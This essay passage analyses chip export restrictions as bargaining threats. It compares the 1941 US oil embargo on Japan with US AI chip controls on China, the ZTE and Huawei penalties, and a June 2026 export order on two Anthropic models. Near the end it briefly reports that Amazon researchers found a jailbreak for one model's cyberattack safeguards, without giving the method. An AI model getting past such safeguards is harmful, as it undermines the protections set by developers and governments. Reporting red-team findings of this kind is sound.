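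A Japanese buyer now needed two permissions, a licence to export the oil and a permit to pay for it with frozen money. On 31 July Sumner Welles, the under-secretary of state, proposed rules for the export licences in a letter, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* (1941). Japan could keep buying ordinary grades of petrol and oil up to the amounts normal in 1935–36. Meanwhile, the committee in charge of frozen funds would hold all applications for oil, and the letter gave no date for the committee to start granting them. Roosevelt approved the plan with the note "SW OK. FDR".

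A week later the Treasury Department (1941) circulated a procedure under which the committee would refuse any oil shipment that lacked an export licence. The department was still considering whether to let Japan pay from frozen accounts while it seemed to have other money, so even a buyer with a licence might have no permitted way to pay.

According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, the committee had three members. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who wanted a complete stop, dominated it. Roosevelt and Welles were at a conference off Newfoundland that summer, and the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, was on holiday. Acheson and the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, refused every Japanese request. Britain and the Netherlands had also frozen Japan's assets, and together the three governments cut off 50 to 75% of its foreign trade. When Roosevelt found out that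 no oil was moving, he let the stoppage continue.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt had lost control. *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of the freeze, describes the two standard accounts. Irvine Anderson blamed a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blamed Acheson for acting on his own. Both thought Roosevelt meant the oil to continue. In *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), Marc Trachtenberg rejects this view, relying on Waldo Heinrichs, who found evidence that Roosevelt had authorised the embargo through Welles. Newspapers also described the measure as a full embargo from the start. Papers Past's *No Oil for Japan*, a New Zealand report of 3 August, appeared within days of Welles's letter.

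The letter doesn't fully support either side. It proves that Roosevelt approved continued sales on paper, but it also ordered a halt without an end date, and he almost certainly knew how the press understood it. Perhaps he approved a limit and then came to prefer, or at least tolerate, a total stop. Either way, Japan could not rely on the measure being adjustable. If officials had taken control of it from the president, he might not be able to deliver oil after a settlement, and if he had chosen the embargo himself, he had abandoned restraint within weeks.

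### What Japan's leaders expected

Record puts Japan's oil stock at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and considerably less if it fought a large campaign. At a conference on 6 September, the planning chief, Teiichi Suzuki, said liquid fuel would run out in nine or ten months, by the following June or July, even under strict civilian rationing. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces' fuel would last two years. By either leader's estimate, waiting would leave the navy unable to fight.

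Japan's naval position was also about to get worse. In late 1941 its fleet had 70% of the tonnage of the US Navy. The Japanese correctly projected from American building programmes that this would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. This is the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell's condition describes.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) objects that the Fearon and Powell models do not explain cases like Japan's. It classifies Japan as a weak but rising state, which under those models should have kept the peace while its power grew. The objection is a good one for the 1930s, but by the autumn of 1941 Japan could no longer expect to grow stronger in peace, because it had lost its oil and faced an American shipbuilding programme it could not match.

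To Japan's leaders, complying looked almost as bad as defeat. Washington wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and to withdraw from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared they would have to give up Manchuria next, and Record asks what would have stopped the Americans from then demanding Korea and Formosa (now Taiwan). Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at these conferences, said that giving in would mean losing what Japan had gained in two earlier wars, against China and Russia. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, said that Japan faced "national ruin whether it decides to fight the United States or submit".

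In the model's terms, Nagano was saying that D + qC was about as large as L. When that is so, racing is the better choice at any value of s above zero. This helps explain how leaders who doubted Japan could win a long war could still choose to fight. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or perhaps a year but had no confidence in the second or third year. Japan planned to take the oil of the Dutch East Indies before its own ran out. A paper for the September conference said this would put the country in "an invincible position", able to supply itself indefinitely. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December to protect that advance from the American fleet.

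Japan's leaders deliberated at length, holding 56 meetings on the question between April and December, and the political scientist Scott Sagan judged their decision rational in how it weighed costs and benefits. Still, they probably overestimated s. The army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, and many officers believed that Americans were too soft and divided to sustain a long war. American officials, for their part, misjudged what Japan would choose. Acheson reasoned that any rational Japanese leader would expect an attack to end in disaster. He may have been right about the likely result of a war, but he neglected how Japan's leaders saw the alternative.

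### Whether any assurance could have worked

Some historians think a settlement was possible as late as the autumn of 1941. John Gripentrog lists several of them in History News Network's *The Road to War between the U.S. and Japan*, including Utley, who faults Hull for inflexibility. Gripentrog disagrees. He argues that Japan's so-called moderates differed from its militarists over methods but shared the aim of dominating Asia, so a settlement would have required one side to give up its entire worldview. If he is right, the demand was too large for any assurance to make it acceptable.

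A smaller demand was under discussion, though. In *American reaction*, the historian Akira Iriye suggests that Roosevelt might have thought it worth resuming oil sales if Japan left south-east Asia and promised not to attack the British or Dutch empires. Such a bargain would have been a far smaller sacrifice for Japan than giving up its conquests in China.

It would also have left Japan dependent on American oil, which Washington could have stopped again whenever it wanted to negotiate over China. Delay favored the Americans, because their army wanted a few more months to prepare the Philippines and their navy would gain more ships each year. A truce would have given Washington that delay while taking Japan past the point at which it could fight. Japan's leaders could see this, so a temporary arrangement might not have reassured them even if the Americans had offered it in good faith.

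*The China Card*, by Sidney Pash, gives a reason to doubt that good faith. Pash argues that American strategy needed Japan's war in China to continue because it tied down Japanese forces that might otherwise attack European colonies or the Soviet Union. When both China and Japan showed interest in mediation in 1939, Stanley Hornbeck, a senior State Department adviser, opposed it, preferring to keep China fighting. If Pash is right, Washington had an interest in withholding the peace that would have made compliance bearable for Japan.

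Fearon's model suggests one kind of assurance that doesn't depend on trust. The side gaining power can hand some of it over, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals take territory to offset their own gains. For Japan this might have meant a large delivery of oil in advance. It would have been convincing because Washington could not take it back, but it would also have fuelled the navy Washington was trying to restrain. A modest demand with guaranteed oil probably could have delayed the war, and perhaps given Germany's setbacks in Russia time to change minds in Tokyo. There is much less reason to think any assurance could have won Japan's withdrawal from China.

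### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like a fuel reserve, a stock of chips lets the target carry on for a while, but chips can run for years. Japan was burning through its oil, so it became weaker in absolute terms with every month it waited. An AI project cut off from new chips would keep its computing power and become weaker only relative to others, so it would have less reason than Japan to act at once, unless it feared that rivals would overtake it.

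Durable chips also give a race more time to succeed, and AI self-improvement could raise s further. If hardware grows fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, and better algorithms add a threefold gain, the low end of Barnett's range, the combined improvement is roughly twelvefold a year. A project with frozen hardware would keep only the threefold part. But if its AI systems did enough of the research to raise the algorithmic gain to twelvefold, well within Barnett's range of up to 60, the project would advance as fast without new chips as it used to with them. The main doubt is whether research could speed up that much on a fixed number of chips, since testing new algorithms also takes computing power.

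Success may also be harder to achieve than these figures imply. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If so, a race could let a project escape its dependence on a chip supplier without giving its government a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. The value of s depends on whether the project is seeking that independence or that advantage.

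Whether a threatened project races also depends on who makes the threat. If Taiwan stopped deliveries, an American developer could race for months or years on the chips it already had. If the US government cut off the developer's electricity or cloud contracts, the race could end the same day. A home government therefore has an advantage however frightening its threat is, because the developer would have almost no time to escape. A foreign supplier lacks this advantage, so it has a greater need for a convincing promise.

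A company also has less to lose by complying than an empire does. Its owners can invest elsewhere, its staff can find other jobs, and a limit on training need not end the business. Racing in defiance of its own government could expose its managers to prosecution, and employees might refuse to take part or report the work to the authorities. Fearon's commitment problem, which arises when nobody can enforce a bargain, is also milder for a company because it can sometimes take a supplier or its own government to court, although that is of little use against a foreign export ban.

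Those protections would be much weaker for a state programme that depended on foreign chips. No court could enforce a promise between its government and a foreign supplier, and leaders who saw second place as a national defeat might weigh compliance much as Nagano did.

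## Conditional restrictions and permanent denial: US chip controls on China

China is the only country that has had to build advanced AI without free access to the best foreign chips. The United States began restricting sales to Chinese buyers in October 2022 and tightened the rules in November 2026. The results are evidence of what a threat to cut off chips can achieve only if Washington was making a threat, though commentators often treat them as such evidence. A conditional restriction limits supply based on stated conduct and ends when that conduct changes. Denial also withholds chips but has no such terms.

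### Four tests of a conditional restriction

A restriction is conditional if the supplier has told the target what it must do, can observe whether the target has done it, has promised to lift the restriction in return, and would not have imposed the restriction anyway. Truman's cutoff of supplies to the French army in the Aosta Valley met all four criteria.

If the supplier makes no demand, the target has to guess what would satisfy it. If nobody can observe compliance, a target that complies can't prove it. If the supplier doesn't promise relief, the target has no reason to expect that complying will help. It is harder to judge whether the supplier would have imposed the restriction anyway, because that depends on its motives. One clue is whether the restriction would still be useful to the supplier after the target complied. For example, a council that closes a swimming pool until vandalism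 stops has good reason to reopen it afterwards, unless it already wanted to sell the site.

### What Washington asked of Beijing

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. It tightened these controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which covered more equipment and more goods made abroad with American technology. None of these rules specified anything that Beijing could do to have the controls lifted. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. No Chinese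 concession could satisfy that aim, because supplying the chips would shrink the lead.

Chinese companies could not earn an exemption through their conduct either. Since 2023 the rules have applied to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. A laboratory that let foreign inspectors watch every training run would have faced the same presumption of licence denial as one that allowed no inspections.

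The US government came closest to making access to chips depend on a buyer's conduct with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan to license chip exports worldwide. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted large chip clusters and the best American models to go to places that accepted certain safety and security measures. China could not qualify. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

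The US government then banned sales of two chips to China and later allowed them. Nvidia had designed one of them, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government stopped its sale to China by requiring a licence, citing the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July the government said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Beijing was therefore able to get a chip restriction lifted by resuming those exports. But Washington had not asked for this when the ban began, it had nothing to do with AI, and Beijing had created its own leverage by holding back the magnets.

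The H200 is a considerably stronger chip. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order, that shipments to China would be no more than half of those to US customers, and that the buyer would screen remote users. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips. The government would collect 25% of the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

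Those were real conditions, but they applied to Nvidia and its customers, and meeting all of them guaranteed only a review. None of them depended on what Chinese developers trained or how Beijing regulated them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) points out that US approval still stood. A Chinese buyer that had met every American condition could therefore still lose its supply, so a promise from Washington is not enough to assure supply if the seller can also stop shipping.

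On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule against Chinese developers renting American chips in data centres abroad, which they had been doing mostly in South-East Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies based in China more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*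 (2026) that the best chips were "simply not for sale".

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua (2026). But coercion requires a demand, and Washington had demanded nothing of Beijing. Its demand was of data centres already serving large Chinese customers, which had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that within weeks some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. The deadline may not explain all of this, since manufacturers were also stopping shipments to the region. Still, the operators, unlike Chinese developers, had a choice that would make a difference to them.

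Meanwhile the two governments were discussing how each should use AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After a further summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the Shenzhen talks produced no new agreement on advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). Washington was seeking commitments about AI while withholding chips, and it did not offer chips in exchange for those commitments.

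| Measure | Demand on Beijing | Could Washington observe compliance? | Relief promised | Would Washington have acted anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | None | Nothing to observe | None | Yes |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | None at first, then magnet exports | Yes | Only once talks were under way | Probably |
| H200 licences, January 2026 | None, only terms for sellers and buyers | Partly, for those terms | A case-by-case review | Yes, the ban dated from 2022 |
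| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | None | Nothing to observe | None | Yes |

Washington's changes of course on chip controls may have hurt the credibility of its future promises more than a steady ban would have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that Washington was sending mixed signals about its goals. Beijing saw its access improve after trade retaliation, summits and lobbying by Nvidia, and worsen after a smuggling scandal. A target that sees restrictions come and go for reasons unrelated to its AI conduct has little incentive to change that conduct.

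### Deny, sell or trade

People who defend denial usually start from the chips' importance. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the AI developer Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He said the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese chips and were probably made in a hundred times the quantity. On this view, selling even older chips is dangerous. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with chips of the H200's generation, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% higher cost. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that selling up to the legal cap would add more than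 250% to the processing power China would otherwise have had in 2026.

Actual sales were probably far below the cap. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. IAPS calculated that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, would need 280,000 to match the computing power that one large American site had in March.

The best argument for denial concerns timing. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than chips. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of two or three years could be worth more than China's dependence on US chips over the following twenty years. Some supporters of denial also want American developers to slow down for safety, as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, and think this is acceptable only if China slows down too. But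 denial gives Beijing no reason to accept any limit on the systems it builds with the chips it has.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued for selling chips to China. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The strategic argument is that every American chip sold in China takes the place of one from Huawei, which deprives Chinese chipmakers of the revenue and experience they need to catch up and keeps Chinese developers tied to American products. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) added that refusing to sell the H200 only slows Chinese companies down, because they can run finished models on large numbers of weaker chips.

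Chhabra replied that Beijing will accept dependence only until it can make its own chips. Even if so, dependence would give the US leverage in the meantime, because Washington can't threaten to stop deliveries it isn't making. The bigger difficulty is that Washington might not be willing to carry out the threat. The companies that profit from the sales would lobby against stopping them, and the more they sold, the harder they would lobby. So dependence would raise C, the harm a cutoff would do to China, but could lower p, the chance that a cutoff would happen.

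A third possibility, which has had the fewest advocates in Washington, is to allow China a stated supply of chips in return for stated limits on its most dangerous AI work. The draft treaty that would reserve chip sales for its members is built on the same exchange. The great advantage of this exchange is that it addresses what Chinese developers do with their chips, whereas denial can only reduce how many they have. It would also offer something Beijing wants. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said it was very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the November rule but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*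 (2026).

But a government that wants chips may not accept limits to get them. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group called it hubris to assume that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology. If that assumption is wrong about middle powers, it is surely more wrong about China. IAPS raised a more practical objection, that nobody can feasibly control who uses exported chips or what for. A supplier could easily check whether deliveries stayed under a cap but would struggle to tell whether a buyer kept a promise about using the chips.

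### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium compared two American policies in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. It measured the gap between the total computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Under the transactional policy, Trump makes a deal that channels Chinese renting through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, his administration and Congress close off renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each policy has two possible outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

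| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chipmaking expands slowly | Gap in 2030 if it expands fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Both scenarios depend on closing the back doors, which is a lot to assume given that Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Rhodium itself expects an outcome between the two, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the United States from committing to either policy, while Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance.

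If Chinese chipmaking would expand at the same pace under either policy, the table shows that enforcement always leaves China further behind than a deal does (17 against 5 with slow expansion, and 5 against 3 with fast expansion). But if enforcement causes the fast expansion, the proper comparison is between strict enforcement with fast expansion and a deal with slow expansion. Both end at 5, so the United States would have given up the revenue, and the leverage that comes with it, for no lasting gain. Enforcement would still give the United States a larger advantage in 2027, at 12 against 7, because new factories take years to build. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come before 2030 can therefore support enforcement even if it speeds up Chinese chipmaking.

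### Did the controls speed up China's own chipmaking?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that losing access to American chips forced Chinese companies to develop domestic substitutes and ways to need less hardware, creating a parallel industry beyond Western influence. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the latest curbs to hurt in the short term but also to give Beijing more reason to develop domestic chips quickly. When Nvidia stopped shipping the H200, an analyst told Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. Tao's article appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in making that claim, but the claim is plausible because companies that lose a supplier generally look for another.

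It is much less certain that the controls enlarged the national effort. Beijing set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first rule, and Chhabra counts more than a decade of heavy spending. He argues that self-sufficiency is a settled goal that American sales would not change. But this earlier drive was not entirely independent of American pressure, because Washington had cut off ZTE and Huawei by 2020.

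The best evidence comes from the periods when Washington allowed sales. In 2025, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. IFP suggested that Beijing may have been protecting the market for domestic chips or holding out for a better American chip, the B30A. If it was protecting the market, the drive for self-reliance continues whatever the United States sells. If it was bargaining, the episode is little evidence about chipmaking but suggests that Beijing treats access as negotiable. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H200s once both governments let them. The state seems to have wanted self-reliance more than the companies did, and the controls seem to have served its aim by pushing companies that would have preferred Nvidia to buy from Huawei.

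Having more customers doesn't necessarily enable Chinese chipmakers to produce more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. That projection assumes, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an even lower range of roughly 1 to 2% for 2026, based on 62,000 to 160,000 top-end chip equivalents from Huawei against 6.89 million of American design. Tao reports that China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, raised its total capacity by about 10% in a year, but most of that is for ordinary chips. One of Tao's sources names the most advanced lithography machines as the remaining bottleneck.

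Because of that bottleneck, the two kinds of control need to be considered separately. Limits on chip sales give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, while limits on chipmaking equipment restrict how many chips China can make. Through 2026 the equipment limits seem to have mattered more. The controls have probably increased China's demand for its own chips, but it can make fewer of them than if it could buy the machines. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, expects controls to delay China without securing a lasting American lead, which is consistent with this evidence. The length of the delay depends on when China can make advanced lithography machines itself, which nobody outside the effort can predict with much confidence.

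### Why denial cannot also serve as a threat

Even if a few years of Chinese weakness justify denial, Washington could not use the same controls to make China accept a limit on AI. In the formula (p − q)C > D, p and q are both 1 under denial, because China goes without the chips whether it defies Washington or complies. The left side is therefore zero, however harsh the controls are.

Washington could announce tomorrow that it will lift the controls in return for a cap on Chinese training runs. Beijing would then have to ask whether the United States would want to keep the bargain. Let v be what Washington gains each year from Chinese compliance, and w what it loses each year by letting China have the chips. If breaking the bargain would end China's compliance, Washington has a reason to keep it only while

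v > w

People who favour denial believe that w is very large. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to believe a US promise to end denial, because Washington would be better off resuming the cutoff even if China then abandoned the cap.

A smaller offer could be more believable. Suppose v is 30 and the United States would lose 50 by giving China unrestricted access, but only 20 by giving it access to H200-class chips. The United States would then have a reason to break a bargain over unrestricted access and a reason to keep one over H200s. The smaller bargain must still be worth enough to China. If China would lose 60 without the H200s and the promise creates a gap of 0.8 between p and q, compliance is worth 48 to China, which is enough if meeting the demand means losing 40 but not if it means losing 50. These numbers are only illustrative, but by this reasoning the United States might be able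 to deny its best chips permanently and bargain with older ones if it asked for something modest.

The January 2026 rule already draws a line of this kind, because it sets a performance ceiling and keeps the presumption against licences above it. To turn the lower tier into a conditional restriction, BIS would have to add terms about how Chinese developers use AI, say how it would check compliance, and commit to granting licences to those that complied. Chips would also have to be reaching China before a threat to cut them off had any force. At present, Washington can only offer to lift restrictions that are already in place.

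Renting might suit such a bargain better than selling, because an American cloud company can end a customer's access the same day and can see at least how much computing power the customer uses. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Chinese developers would rent in this way. Washington could then threaten to cut off chips already in use, but unless it demanded something in return for access, the arrangement would only be a source of revenue. Beijing would understand this too, and would probably rent what it could while continuing to build its own chips.

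Someone in Washington would also need the authority to deliver on an assurance. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS announcement (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, an assurance that ends when either leaves office. Congress is meanwhile moving to bind the president. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would write the ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, and McGuire welcomes it because it would prevent backsliding. That helps a policy of denial, but a president who wanted to offer Blackwells in return for a Chinese concession would first have to persuade Congress to change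 the law.

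## Stating the demand and the way out: ZTE, Huawei and Anthropic

The chip controls made no demand that Beijing could meet, but the US government has sometimes offered individual companies a deal. In April 2018 it cut off the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American parts, then published its terms for restoring access. In May 2019 it restricted sales to ZTE's larger competitor, Huawei, and it has never agreed terms for lifting the restrictions. In June 2026 it used export controls against an American company, Anthropic, and removed them after 18 days.

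### ZTE: a published price for relief

ZTE was already on probation when the ban took effect. In March 2017 it had settled charges of supplying Iranian telecoms networks with American equipment, shipping equipment to North Korea and misleading investigators. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018), ZTE paid $892 million and promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. BIS also imposed a seven-year export ban but suspended it for as long as ZTE kept the agreement. BIS later found that ZTE had lied about the discipline and had paid bonuses to people involved in the violations, and it activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

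ZTE could no longer take part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) reported that its major operating activities had ceased. The company still had enough cash, so the loss of its suppliers had stopped it.

At that point ZTE could only wait seven years or ask Washington to reconsider. President Trump provided the way out. On 13 May he announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). On 7 June Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, announced a new settlement.

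Before BIS would lift the ban, ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine and place another $400 million in escrow at an American bank. It also had to replace its entire board and everyone at or above the rank of senior vice-president, submit nine audit reports, and accept ten years of oversight by a team of compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS could activate a new, suspended ban if ZTE committed any further violation during those ten years. The U.S. Department of Commerce lifted the original ban shortly after ZTE made the escrow deposit in July (*Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). In August the department named Roscoe Howard to lead the monitoring (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

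The settlement meets the four tests of a conditional restriction far better than any of the chip controls on China. ZTE knew what it had to do, BIS could check that it had done it, and relief followed promptly. But while the escrow, the monitors and the suspended ban held ZTE to its promises, nothing comparable held the Commerce Department to its own. Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) quotes Ross as saying, "We still retain the power to shut them down again." Senators from both parties were also proposing a law to stop the administration from easing the penalties, so ZTE had to pay without knowing whether Congress would let the ban end.

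ZTE probably accepted such a one-sided deal because the alternative was much worse. In remarks reported by the public broadcaster WSKG, Ross called ZTE a $17 billion company that the ban had more or less put out of business. Suppose the ban would have cost ZTE $17 billion and the settlement cost it $1.4 billion. Under the formula (p − q)C > D, the settlement was worth accepting if it lowered the chance of a continued ban by more than about 8 percentage points. The true threshold was higher because the settlement also required the directors to give up their positions, but a fairly weak assurance would still have been enough.

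Clear terms were not enough by themselves. The 2017 agreement also specified exactly how ZTE could avoid the ban, but ZTE cheated anyway, perhaps because it expected not to be caught or doubted that Washington would carry out the punishment. By June 2018, ZTE no longer doubted that Washington was willing to punish it.

### Huawei: a listing without terms for removal

On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cited a criminal indictment that accused Huawei of illegally supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services. BIS also listed 68 Huawei affiliates outside the United States and said it would refuse licences by default. The rule named no fine, change of management or monitoring arrangement that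 would get Huawei off the list.

Huawei would have had trouble getting off the list even if someone had proposed terms. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, decides who is on it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously, so a single department can keep a company on the list even after it complies. A determined president could presumably press the departments to agree, as Trump pressed Commerce over ZTE. Without that pressure, the voting rule raises q for any company considering compliance.

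In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) then listed another 46 Huawei affiliates, again with a presumption of denial. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology if the maker knew they were for Huawei. Until then, foreign factories could still make many of the chips Huawei designed.

Huawei invested in replacing what it had lost, developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and its own AI chips, the Ascend series. DeepSeek was reportedly using Ascend chips by early 2025 to run its latest model (Fortune, 2025). Huawei (2026) reports spending 192.3 billion yuan (about $28 billion) on research and development in 2025, or 21.8% of its revenue, and 1.382 trillion yuan over ten years. Those sums also cover telecoms equipment, phones and cars, so they overstate its spending on chips.

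Huawei recovered slowly. Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak* reports that the company's sales had only just regained their old level in 2024, five years after the listing, and that it still had trouble producing enough working chips for its phones. Growth then fell from 22.4% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei 2025 R&D Spending Reaches Record 192.3B Yuan, 22% of Revenue* (2026).

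Huawei has gained ground in AI chips at home but has not caught up with Nvidia. In September 2026 it announced eleven chips and brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by nine months. It also admitted that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The 960 will go on sale in 2027 and still trail Nvidia's best chip, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that his claim rests on Huawei's own data and that the company concedes Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Even if Xu is right, Huawei won that lead in a market where Washington bans Nvidia's best products.

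Huawei's investment is therefore evidence that a large company can survive years of restriction, at considerable cost. Washington never offered Huawei a deal like ZTE's, so nobody knows whether it would have complied.

### Anthropic: eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released two AI models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of approved organisations for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

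*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The timeline below combines it with Quartz's (2026) report on the weekend talks and two Anthropic announcements, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
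| Friday 12 June, before the order | Officials tell Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department sets a 90-minute deadline |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | The export control order reaches Anthropic |
| Friday, by 10 pm | Anthropic has taken both models offline for everyone |
| Saturday 13 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director hold calls with Anthropic |
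| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for meetings |
| Tuesday 16 June | The talks end without agreement |
| Friday 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and said officials had described the jailbreak only orally. Neither the company's statement nor Herrera and Nolan's description of the letter mentions any terms for lifting the order.

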